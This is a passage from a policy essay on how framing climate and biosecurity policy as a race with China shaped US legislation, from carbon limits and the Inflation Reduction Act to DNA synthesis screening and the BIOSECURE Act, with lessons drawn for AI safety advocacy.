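Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *Why Green Jobs Couldn’t Sell The Climate Bill* that anyone who turns climate policy into jobs policy inherits the existing left-right dispute about how to create jobs. Many conservatives already wanted to create them by cutting taxes, regulation and spending, and saw the climate bill as the opposite of all three. Levi was writing about jobs rather than China, but his point also applies to AI. A safety advocate who presents a rule as good for competitiveness invites the reply that countries compete by deregulating, which Senator Cruz gave in 2025.

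### From a carbon limit to a "Sputnik moment"

The administration kept making the race argument after the carbon limit failed. Shortly after Republicans won the House in November 2010, Energy Secretary Steven Chu called China's successes in clean energy a new "Sputnik Moment", according to the Department of Energy. In his 2011 State of the Union address, Obama told Congress that China was home to the world's largest private solar research facility, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2011). He then used the Sputnik phrase, in a passage reprinted in Paulman's *State of the Union rewind*. This time he asked for research money and a clean electricity target but not a cap, and he did not mention climate change.

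The election explains most of that retreat, because the new House would have rejected a cap however he argued for it. Still, describing clean energy as a race let him argue for it without mentioning the climate. A writer at the climate site DeSmog objected that "making China into the enemy is a very problematic notion", but few politicians seem to have shared the worry. In a 2019 speech, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse was still telling colleagues that China was "blowing us out of the water" on climate action (Senator Whitehouse's office, 2019).

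The framing first caused trouble for the climate in trade policy. In September 2010 the United Steelworkers (2010) filed a petition accusing China of using massive subsidies, forced technology transfer and restrictions on critical materials to overtake the United States in green technology. The BlueGreen Alliance (2010), which joins unions and environmental groups, responded by calling for climate legislation that would make America the "undisputed global leader in the race for clean energy". The US government opened an investigation in October (USTR, *United States Launches Section 301 Investigation into China’s Policies Affecting Trade*, 2010). Senator Charles Schumer said China was trying to "cheat its way to first place in the clean-energy manufacturing race" (AFP, *US to probe China's green-tech trade policies*, 2010).

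Someone who cares only about emissions has good reason to welcome a Chinese subsidy for solar panels, since Chinese taxpayers are paying part of the cost of cleaning up American electricity, but someone in a manufacturing race would see the same subsidy as unfair. There are decent reasons to side with the steelworkers, who were losing their livelihoods. But by talking about winning, environmental groups had made it harder to welcome cheap panels from the country that was ahead.

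### The Inflation Reduction Act

Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It relied on subsidies, mainly tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and factories, and set no limit on carbon emissions. At the signing, Biden (2022) called it "the biggest step forward on climate ever". His trade representative said in a USTR statement that it would help maintain America's "global competitive edge". In *Remarks on the First Anniversary of the Inflation Reduction Act*, Biden (2023) complained that China had dominated clean-energy supply chains and said the law was bringing them home, but he spent much more of the speech on jobs and drug prices.

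No Republican in either chamber voted for the law, but the China argument helped keep the support of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a Democrat whose vote the party needed in an evenly divided Senate. Manchin called the law "first and foremost an energy security bill" (Fortune, 2023). According to *How Manchin kneecapped the climate bill’s EV tax credit* (Holzman, 2022), he would accept a bigger credit for buyers of electric cars only if the cars' supply chains ran through the United States and its allies and excluded Chinese products.

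The resulting rules gave the full credit only to cars whose batteries had parts made in North America and a rising share of minerals, at least 40 per cent by 2024, from the United States or countries with which it had free-trade agreements. Cars with minerals from a "foreign entity of concern", a category likely to include Chinese suppliers, would eventually get no credit. Much of the supply chain the law required did not exist. The Congressional Budget Office's first-year cost estimate was equivalent to credits for about 11,000 cars, in a country where more than 13 million are sold a year. Ben King of the research firm Rhodium Group told Holzman that the bill was still good for the climate, but "Relative to what the bill could have been, it doesn't achieve as much."

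That was worth accepting to get Manchin's vote. Without his vote there would have been no law, and the same deal included subsidies for wind, solar and batteries. Holzman also quotes Jordy Lee, of the Colorado School of Mines, who thought the sourcing rules could help the climate in the long run by reducing the risk that a disruption abroad would put electric cars out of reach.

The Treasury Department later interpreted the rules loosely so that more cars would qualify, and Manchin accused it of breaking the law. He said the law was meant to reduce debt, secure energy and produce it more cleanly, and bring back manufacturing (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Manchin*, 2024). According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, a Treasury official told his committee that one part of even this looser version had cut the number of eligible models from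 more than 40 to 13. Manchin then led an attempt to overturn the rule. Republicans who had never wanted the credit joined him, and Senator Marco Rubio called Biden's approach "a 'Made in China' policy" in a statement from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Biden had argued that America needed electric-car subsidies because of China, and now his opponents were attacking the subsidies for the same reason.

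### What Congress kept in 2025

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that ended some of the credits and left others in place. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and White & Case's *New law changes IRA Tax Credits*. Its last column shows whether the law added restrictions on who may own or finance the company claiming a credit and where the equipment may come from.

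| Credit | After the 2025 law | New limits aimed at foreign adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 30, 2025 | None |
| Home efficiency and rooftop solar bought by homeowners | Ended after December 31, 2025 | None |
| New wind and solar plants | Only if begun by July 4, 2026 or running by the end of 2027 | Ownership and equipment |
| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants | Kept in full for plants begun before 2033 | Ownership and equipment |
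| Energy storage | Kept | Ownership and equipment |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept through 2032 | Ownership |
| Factories making clean-energy parts | Kept, but sooner end for wind parts and critical minerals | Ownership and equipment |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with larger payments for reused carbon | Ownership |

Electric vehicles lost the most federal support. Ending their three tax credits should save the government $190 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits*. Congress cut the expected cost of the factory credit by about half and extended the credit to producers of the coal used in steelmaking. Wind and solar plants that began construction before 2025 keep the older credits, so those payments will continue for years.

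The new sourcing rules go well beyond Manchin's. They exclude companies that a "prohibited foreign entity" owns or effectively controls, and projects that buy too much from one. The category covers entities with ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *IRS Releases Guidance on Use of Foreign Equipment in Clean Energy Projects* (2026) says Congress was aiming at Chinese equipment makers. For construction that starts in 2026, at least 40 per cent of a power plant's direct costs and 55 per cent of a storage project's must go to permitted suppliers, according to JD Supra's *IRS Issues New Guidance on Foreign Entity Restrictions*. A battery project that spent $50 million of its $100 million in direct costs on prohibited suppliers would lose the whole credit.

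The race argument did not reliably protect the measures it was used for. Politicians had talked about China more in connection with solar panels and electric cars than with almost anything else in the law, yet Congress cut support for both early. It did so even though the electric-car credit had the toughest anti-China conditions of all. Support for factories and batteries, which the race argument was also used for, did fairly well, but support for nuclear power and carbon capture survived with little help from that argument.

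Party politics explains the pattern better. Republicans had long liked nuclear power, and oil companies have a stake in carbon capture. Factories employ people in Republican districts, the kind of support Patashnik would expect to protect a reform. Home insulation had no comparable constituency and no Chinese rival, and Congress ended the credit for it within six months.

Solar policy shows how the competition argument differs from the climate argument. Congress kept paying companies to make solar panels in America but set an early deadline for the credits that pay people to install them. This makes some sense if the aim is to take market share from China, although manufacturers still need customers. But panels cut emissions only once they are installed, so it makes very little sense as climate policy.

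Three days after signing the law, Trump issued an order titled "Ending Market Distorting Subsidies for Unreliable, Foreign Controlled Energy Sources", as A&O Shearman's *Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on Inflation Reduction Act* reports. The order treated foreign control as a reason to stop subsidising clean energy, though Biden had cited China's hold on the supply chain as a reason to subsidise it. Advocates kept arguing from competition with China. When the vehicle credits expired, Climate Power's *Federal EV tax credits are finished* warned that "China is not waiting", as Obama had told Congress 15 years earlier.

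### Tariffs from Obama to Trump

Measures against Chinese products have lasted better than measures for the climate. In 2012 the Obama administration imposed duties on Chinese solar cells after a US-based manufacturer complained about subsidies and dumping. In 2018 Trump added a 30 per cent tariff on most imported panels, designed to fall each year. Biden, who had promised the most ambitious climate policy in American history, extended the tariff in 2022 but exempted the two-sided panels that large solar farms use.

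The same year, Biden's officials were investigating whether Chinese companies were avoiding the older duties by assembling panels in Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Developers began postponing projects because they feared the cost of new duties, and Biden suspended any for two years. The climate and industrial goals conflicted, and for once Biden put climate first, but only until the suspension ended in June 2024 and the duties took effect. A second trade case against the same four countries led to preliminary duties that autumn under Biden and final duties in 2025 under Trump.

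Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese cars in 2018. In 2024 Biden raised it to 100 per cent for electric cars and doubled the tariff on Chinese solar cells to 50 per cent. Trump kept both increases when he returned to office. Very few Chinese electric cars were on sale in the United States when Biden raised the tariff, so buyers lost little immediately. But the tariff kept out the cheap models that were spreading in other countries, and it is hard to estimate how many more electric cars Americans would have bought without it.

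In *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimated what installers would have paid for solar panels if governments had favoured their own manufacturers. They assumed that manufacturers get better at making panels as they make more of them, so when panels and materials cross borders freely, experience gained in one country lowers prices in others too. They compared what happened with a scenario in which domestic manufacturers supply a growing share of each country's panels over ten years, so that each country has to learn more from its own, smaller output.

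By that comparison, global supply chains saved installers in the United States, Germany and China $67 billion between 2008 and 2020. If countries turned to domestic production after 2020, panels would cost about 20 to 30 per cent more in 2030 than with open trade. In another version of the abstract, the top of that range is 25 per cent.

These figures are for a retreat from global supply chains, which is a bigger change than any one tariff, and American buyers kept importing panels from Southeast Asia after the first duties on China. Panels are also only part of a solar farm's cost. If they made up a third of the total, a 25 per cent rise in their price would add about 8 per cent to the project's cost. That would stop some projects, but not most. Climate advocates were trying to speed up construction, though, and even an 8 per cent increase would slow it.

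John Helveston, the study's lead author, welcomed the Inflation Reduction Act and asked officials not to carry it out "in a protectionist manner", according to George Washington University's *Global Collaboration Saved Countries $67 Billion in Solar Panel Production Costs*. Congress has since moved further toward protectionism.

### What rivalry did for prices

Rivalry also helped make solar power cheap. Panel prices fell by roughly nine-tenths during the 2010s, largely because China wanted to dominate the industry and spent heavily to do it. Beinecke noted in 2009 that Suntech, then China's largest panel maker, was selling panels in America for less than they cost to make and ship. She also listed South Korea's plans for car batteries and European subsidies for power grids and insulation. Each government wanted the industry for itself, and together they paid for far more production than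 any of them would have supported for the climate alone.

American politicians competed too. A year after the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden counted $240 billion in private clean-energy manufacturing investments that companies had announced since he took office. Companies may not have built everything they announced, and the tax credits would have attracted investors however politicians argued for them. But the credits passed partly because Manchin wanted to bring supply chains home, so the rivalry was partly responsible for whatever companies built.

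Competition between countries lowers clean energy prices everywhere when governments subsidise their manufacturers and keep buying from one another, but if they shut out a rival's products, each loses some of the benefit of what the others have learned. Politicians in Washington used the same speeches about winning to support both policies, and over time the mix shifted from subsidies towards barriers. Some protection may be justified on security grounds, since a country that buys nearly everything from one supplier is vulnerable in a crisis, but it doesn't make solar power any cheaper.

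### How far the comparison with AI goes

By the standards of 2009, the United States lost the race. China now makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels. American workers and investors missed out on an industry, as Norris and Jenkins had warned, but American emissions still fell. A solar panel in Texas displaces the same amount of gas whether it was made in Ohio or Jiangsu. Countries that race to install panels cut emissions regardless of who wins, and those that lose can buy panels from the winner.

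A race to build the most capable AI may increase the danger that safety advocates want to reduce. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that wants to finish first does so by giving up safety, and if its system fails, the losing teams suffer the disaster too. A climate advocate who exaggerates the race with China risks tariffs, higher prices and some wasted subsidies, but an AI safety advocate who does the same risks helping to cause such a disaster. So even if competition framing had worked perfectly for clean energy, that would be weak evidence that it is safe to use for AI.

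Some parts of AI policy resemble solar power. If American and Chinese laboratories competed to find the best way of aligning AI systems, and published what they found, both countries would be safer whoever came first. The same is true of software that finds and repairs security flaws, as long as attackers cannot use it equally well. Advocates seeking government money for such research can appeal to American leadership with less risk than those who make the same appeal for frontier models.

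The carbon limit is the closest match to an AI safety rule, because it would have restrained American companies to avoid a shared danger. Krupp and Graham argued as well as anyone could that it would help beat China, but Congress never passed it. Congress did pass subsidies, which are roughly equivalent to research funding for AI, and sourcing rules against China, which are roughly equivalent to chip controls. California has run its own cap-and-trade system since 2013 and extended it twice, without needing a national race to justify it. Like the state AI laws, it succeeded where the politics were favorable. A national carbon limit was also bound to be difficult to pass in a country that produces so much oil, gas and coal, so the China argument may have had little to do with its failure.

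Politicians in both parties came to routinely describe clean energy as a race with China, and opponents of climate policy learned to use the same argument against subsidies for electric cars and solar power. The policies Washington would support narrowed from a limit on carbon to a set of tax credits, and then to the credits that helped American factories and industries Republicans already liked, while the barriers against Chinese goods grew under every president. Defenders of the race argument can point to Manchin's vote, which made the 2022 law possible. They can also point to the power plants and factories that companies built before Congress cut the law back, which will keep reducing emissions whatever happens to the credits.

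## Biosecurity argued as defence and as biotechnology competition

Climate advocates who appealed to the national interest mostly talked about the race with China. People who work on epidemics and biological weapons have made two appeals. From about 2000 they described disease as a threat to security, an argument that doesn't depend on having a rival country. More recently, some have also described biotechnology as a race with China. Biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous germs and toxins, is therefore a good field for separating the effects of appealing to fear from those of appealing to rivalry.

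### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a health problem, AIDS in Africa, with US Vice President Al Gore in the chair. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, which stressed that the epidemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". The resolution's practical measures were more modest and mostly concerned peacekeepers, whom governments were to train in prevention and offer voluntary testing.

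The largest American funding came three years later, when President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on AIDS treatment and prevention abroad. He called the programme, PEPFAR, a "work of mercy", and evangelical Christians and AIDS activists backed it strongly, so the security argument was only part of the reason for the funding. PEPFAR continued under the next three presidents, until President Trump's freeze on foreign aid interrupted it in January 2025.

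In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe used securitization theory to weigh the benefits and risks of presenting the disease as a security threat. Doing so may bring advocates attention and money. But it also shifts the response from civil society to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It makes foreign aid depend on the donor's self-interest instead of altruism. Governments may treat soldiers and officials first because the state relies on them. And describing the disease as an overwhelming threat undermines efforts to stop people from fearing those who have it.

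Elbe didn't conclude that advocates should give up security language. He thought the theory could not settle the dilemma, but that people who knew the dangers could reduce some of them. The resolution's focus on peacekeepers fits his worry that soldiers would come first. His worry about intelligence agencies has a parallel in AI policy, where the director of the National Security Agency now decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Neither development required anyone to believe in a race.

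### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) counted 22 cases and five deaths. In January 2002, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation against bioterrorism. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, disease surveillance, better networks and extra hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff, which also helped them deal with ordinary outbreaks, but the increase in laboratory spending was brief.

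The Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies have little reason to develop a treatment for smallpox if they may never sell a dose, so the government promised to be the customer. The government cancelled the first large contract, worth $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, in 2006 without receiving any vaccine.

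BioShield money could be used only against threats that the Department of Homeland Security had identified, such as anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiation. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* points out that Congress kept this focus a year after the SARS outbreak had shown that natural diseases could be as dangerous as terrorist attacks.

Public health critics complained that biodefence was crowding out research on more common diseases. In 2004 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.63 billion on biodefence and $287 million on lung infections, according to *Lung Infection*, which argues that such infections deserve much more. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter making a similar complaint about research grants. NIH officials replied that the biodefence money was new and had not come out of other budgets. The spending figures don't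 show who was right, because nobody knows what Congress would have given to lung research without the anthrax letters. The figures are also rough, since *Lung Infection* describes assigning research money to particular diseases as "horribly inexact".

The evidence of displacement is clearer in local health departments. In 2003 they took staff off other work for a campaign to vaccinate hospital and emergency workers against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. The government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in the first stage, but only about 40,000 took part.

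Biodefence may also have created new dangers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the multi-billion-dollar funding increase went to the type of work most likely to cause concern, though reviewers later flagged very few experiments. The research may have been safe, or reviewers may have had no good way to weigh its risks and benefits. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

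The threat used to justify biodefence spending was easy to broaden. After bird flu made headlines in 2005, Bush and Congress budgeted hundreds of millions of dollars for pandemic flu vaccines. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to prepare for natural as well as man-made threats. Routine public health still got no stable funding, but BARDA helped finance several Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised them under an emergency power from the BioShield Act. Politicians who feared anthrax had therefore paid for programmes that helped against a disease they had not foreseen, 16 years later and after the presidency had changed party twice.

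Patashnik's account of lasting reforms fits BARDA well, since it has a statute, a budget, permanent staff and companies that want its contracts. Bell's theory fits the laboratories better, because their extra funding shrank as the memory of the attacks faded.

### Indonesia's flu samples

Countries send flu virus samples to laboratories that work with the World Health Organization (WHO), and the laboratories use them to track new strains and prepare vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing its samples around the beginning of 2007, when it had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain, without the government's permission, to make a vaccine that most Indonesians probably could not afford.

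Indonesia's complaint was mainly about fairness, and it would have made the same complaint if nobody had called flu a security threat. But treating flu as a security threat made the quarrel worse. Rich countries were stockpiling vaccines to protect their own people, as Elbe expected governments to do once they thought of disease in terms of threat and defence. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, also suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons. She offered no good evidence, but the United States had a large biodefence programme, some of it secret, which made the suspicion easier to believe.

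In 2011, WHO's members agreed that countries would share samples, and that manufacturers using the system would contribute money and set aside some vaccines or provide other help for poorer countries. The damage to cooperation therefore lasted about four years, and governments repaired it by addressing fairness instead of security.

### A commission for winning the biotechnology race

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defence act for 2022. Its legal task was to review advances in the field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), went well beyond a review and has a section called "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". The commission wanted the country both to move faster than China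 and to slow China down, as National Law Review (2025) reported. It warned that without action within three years, the country risked "a setback from which we may never recover", as quoted in CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*.

The commission's main recommendation was that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract private investment, according to Bio.News' *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness*. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission finished its work in 2024, before President Trump's officials held back billions in medical research grants from leading universities and forced out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. The request for more money was poorly timed because the administration had already begun making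 cuts.

The report's safety chapter, NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, is more ambitious than the rest of the report might suggest. It proposes a new regulator, probably in the Commerce Department, that would license high-containment laboratories, pay for safety research, protect whistleblowers and enforce the screening of DNA orders. The commission wants the United States to win the biotechnology race, and it argues that clear rules would give American scientists the confidence to "out-innovate the world".

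The commission did not want oversight that could stop research. The chapter calls a moratorium "essentially a stop-work order on innovation" and counts the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as a similar response. It says China is advancing too quickly for the United States to improve biosafety rules "in stops and starts". This is a fairly clear case of narrowing, because the commission accepts inspections, licences and reporting but treats a halt as a loss to China. The commission also has a reasonable objection unrelated to China, that governments resort to moratoriums when they have failed to prepare anything better.

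### The BIOSECURE Act

Congress acted sooner to keep Chinese companies out. On December 18, 2025, Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act as part of the annual defence bill, after an earlier version failed in the previous Congress. According to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026), federal agencies may not contract with anyone who uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract. The law also restricts federal grants.

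The 2024 bill named five companies, including the genetics company BGI and the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec. Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) notes that the final law names none. The law relies partly on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, and the White House budget office must publish its own first list by December 18, 2026. Under the later deadlines set out in Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), the ban will start in about August 2028 for companies on the Defense Department's list if officials use all the time the law allows.

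Supporters of the law had security reasons as well as competitive ones, since they feared that Chinese companies would collect Americans' genetic data. Either way, the law applies to suppliers based on who they are, not how safely they work. BGI and GenScript both belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen DNA orders. GenScript, a large supplier with major operations in China, helped found the group in 2009. In 2025 the House committee on China wrote to the FBI and the director of national intelligence about its concerns over GenScript, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026).

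### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online from suppliers that build the requested sequence and mail it to them. Screening means comparing each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a good reason to want it. Screening is probably the safety measure that the new interest in biotechnology could help or harm most.

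Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States began with fear of misuse, not competition with China. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the concern to 2002, when scientists built a working poliovirus from its published sequence and pieces of DNA they had bought. One of them said it was a warning that terrorists could make weapons "without needing the real thing". In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Suppliers developed their own screening, partly to protect their reputations and partly to influence the regulations they expected. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and took 13 years to update it.

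The first federal requirement for nucleic acid synthesis screening came from AI policy. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which presented screening as a way to manage AI's risks. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages. Suppliers were to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) from April 2025, and of at least 50 from October 2026.

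In his executive order of May 5, 2025 on biological research, Trump told officials to replace this framework with a stronger one within 90 days, but they took 18 months. During that time the status of the earlier requirement was unresolved, although both administrations said they wanted screening.

The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as a clear improvement:

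- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has tested. They must also verify customers and report suspicious orders.
- Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

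The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after Biden's framework would have reached the 50-nucleotide limit. It covers only people who receive federal research money, though the 2025 order was meant to cover everyone. Privately funded work makes up an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens. NIST must write the standards, test the software and try to trick the suppliers, with no guaranteed funding for this work. The administration has asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget by more than half.

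*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes experts who welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA and listed their gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that machines already in laboratories remain a risk and that there are other ways to make a dangerous germ. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic.

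### Screening as a competitive advantage

Supporters of screening increasingly describe it as good for American leadership. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) called for safeguards while ensuring that the country "maintains its biotechnology edge". In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require all suppliers to screen. Cotton's office promised in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) that the bill would "ensure American leadership in biosecurity". According to Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, the commission's call for reform partly inspired the bill. The race report therefore did help to put a safety measure before Congress.

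The competitive argument is sounder for DNA synthesis screening than for most AI rules. A supplier that screens pays for software and expert staff, so a careless rival can undercut it. Requiring every supplier to screen removes that disadvantage. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that companies unwilling to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Screening also delays very little research, whereas a rule that slowed AI development would take away something the leading companies value.

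In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) think that more DNA suppliers could start screening orders without a treaty, to keep their access to American customers. The United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and they estimate that a rule for all its suppliers could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening rule, but some of its suppliers already screen, and others might do so to keep American customers.

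The BIOSECURE Act works against this plan. A Chinese company that expects Washington to blacklist it whatever it does has less reason to spend money on screening for American customers. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that mistrust between the two countries discourages suppliers from sharing information about suspicious customers. Unless suppliers compare orders, they may miss the trick Esvelt described, in which someone buys half of a dangerous sequence from an American company and half from a Chinese one.

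Arguments about leadership have not yet produced a law that makes DNA synthesis screening compulsory for everyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A House bill followed in August. As of mid-November neither the House bill nor the Senate bill had passed, and NTI was urging Congress to combine them early in 2027.

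Members of Congress had introduced screening bills as early as July 2023, before the first BIOSECURE bill, yet only the ban on Chinese companies became law. The ban had the advantage of being included in a defence bill that Congress passes every year, but its supporters had managed to get it into that bill, and nobody did the same for screening.

### A restriction that ignored the race

The same May 2025 executive order restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more contagious, more deadly or harder to treat. It directed agencies to stop paying for such work in countries like China and to suspend it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. A month earlier, the biotechnology commission had said that China's progress meant the United States could not risk stops and starts.

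Trump and his supporters were afraid of an accident. Many of them believe that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and that American grants had supported risky work there. They saw China as a careless partner in this research, so they wanted to do less of it rather than do it faster than the Chinese.

The permanent policy followed in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy bans federal funding for certain high-risk studies and requires independent review for more of the others. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it replaces a short list of regulated pathogens with a judgement about what an experiment could lead to. The policy also covers some research abroad. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping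 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mentions keeping America's "global leadership in biotechnology" only as a reason to value research that the government will now limit.

Rivalry does affect one exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that purely computational work is exempt unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as one from a country of concern. The exemption covers software that could help design new germs, although such software is just as dangerous when an American writes it alone.

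This restriction on gain-of-function research is the clearest example in biosecurity of a government slowing its own country's research. It came about through fear of an accident, without any promise that it would help to beat China. AI safety advocates should be careful about drawing encouragement from it. Gain-of-function research is a small field with little commercial value, and after Covid-19 many Republicans distrusted the scientists who defended it. AI companies have far more money and political allies. The restriction also may not last. The Obama administration paused funding for similar experiments in 2014, and the first Trump administration lifted that pause in 2017.

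### What fear won and what rivalry won

| Measure | Main argument for it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA and emergency authorisation of vaccines | Fear of bioterrorism, then of pandemics | In law since 2004 and 2006 |
| Limits on gain-of-function research | Fear of an accident | Executive policy |
| DNA screening for federally funded research | Fear of misuse, including with AI | Executive policy, in full force from October 2027 |
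| DNA screening for everyone | Fear of misuse, with American leadership added | Not yet law |
| Ban on Chinese biotechnology companies in federal contracts | Rivalry and fear of espionage | In law since 2025, not yet in force |

Nearly all the safety measures in the table began with fear of a threat, while the main success of arguing from rivalry was a ban on Chinese companies. The two arguments are harder to separate for screening, because its supporters had been making the case for it for twenty years before they added leadership as a reason. The leadership argument probably helped with Republicans such as Cotton, but they were already worried about terrorists.

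Fear also did harm by drawing health workers away from ordinary diseases, prompting funding for research that may have been dangerous, and giving Indonesia a reason for suspicion. These harms resemble some of those that critics blame on talk of a race, so an AI safety advocate who switches from arguments about competition to arguments about security will not escape all of them. But a government that fears disease can work with any country that fears it too, and it can decide that its own scientists are the danger.

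Security framing did not entrench a race in biotechnology. It first narrowed public health's focus to a few biological weapons, but Congress later widened the list and kept agencies and powers that proved useful against Covid-19. Competition framing led official advisers to assume a race and oppose moratoria, and it gave Congress a reason to exclude Chinese suppliers even when they screen their orders. Its defenders can argue that it helped bring universal screening before Congress with bipartisan support and that a law requiring screening would be a real gain, but Congress has not yet passed one.

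## Who spread the race premise, and how much safety advocates contributed

People who cited the race with China to oppose safety measures in 2026 seldom quoted a safety advocate. They may still have got the idea from advocates, because people often pick up an idea without knowing where it came from. Looking at who was promoting the race, when they started and what they wanted from it helps show how much the advocates contributed.

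*When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the fullest attempt to trace who spread the race premise. It starts in 2017 and draws on testimony, advertisements, company submissions to the government, contracts and political donations. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, and he co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric. One of his co-authors based Transformer's history of the race largely on the paper.

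### Companies and contractors

Soon after China published its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that equated the new contest with the space race. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Companies were therefore saying that regulation helps China, years before any legislature considered a law on catastrophic AI risks.

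Others who spread the race premise wanted government contracts. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It might have risen anyway, since every large army was buying AI, but the speeches may have helped.

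By 2025 companies were using the race argument to support almost anything. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

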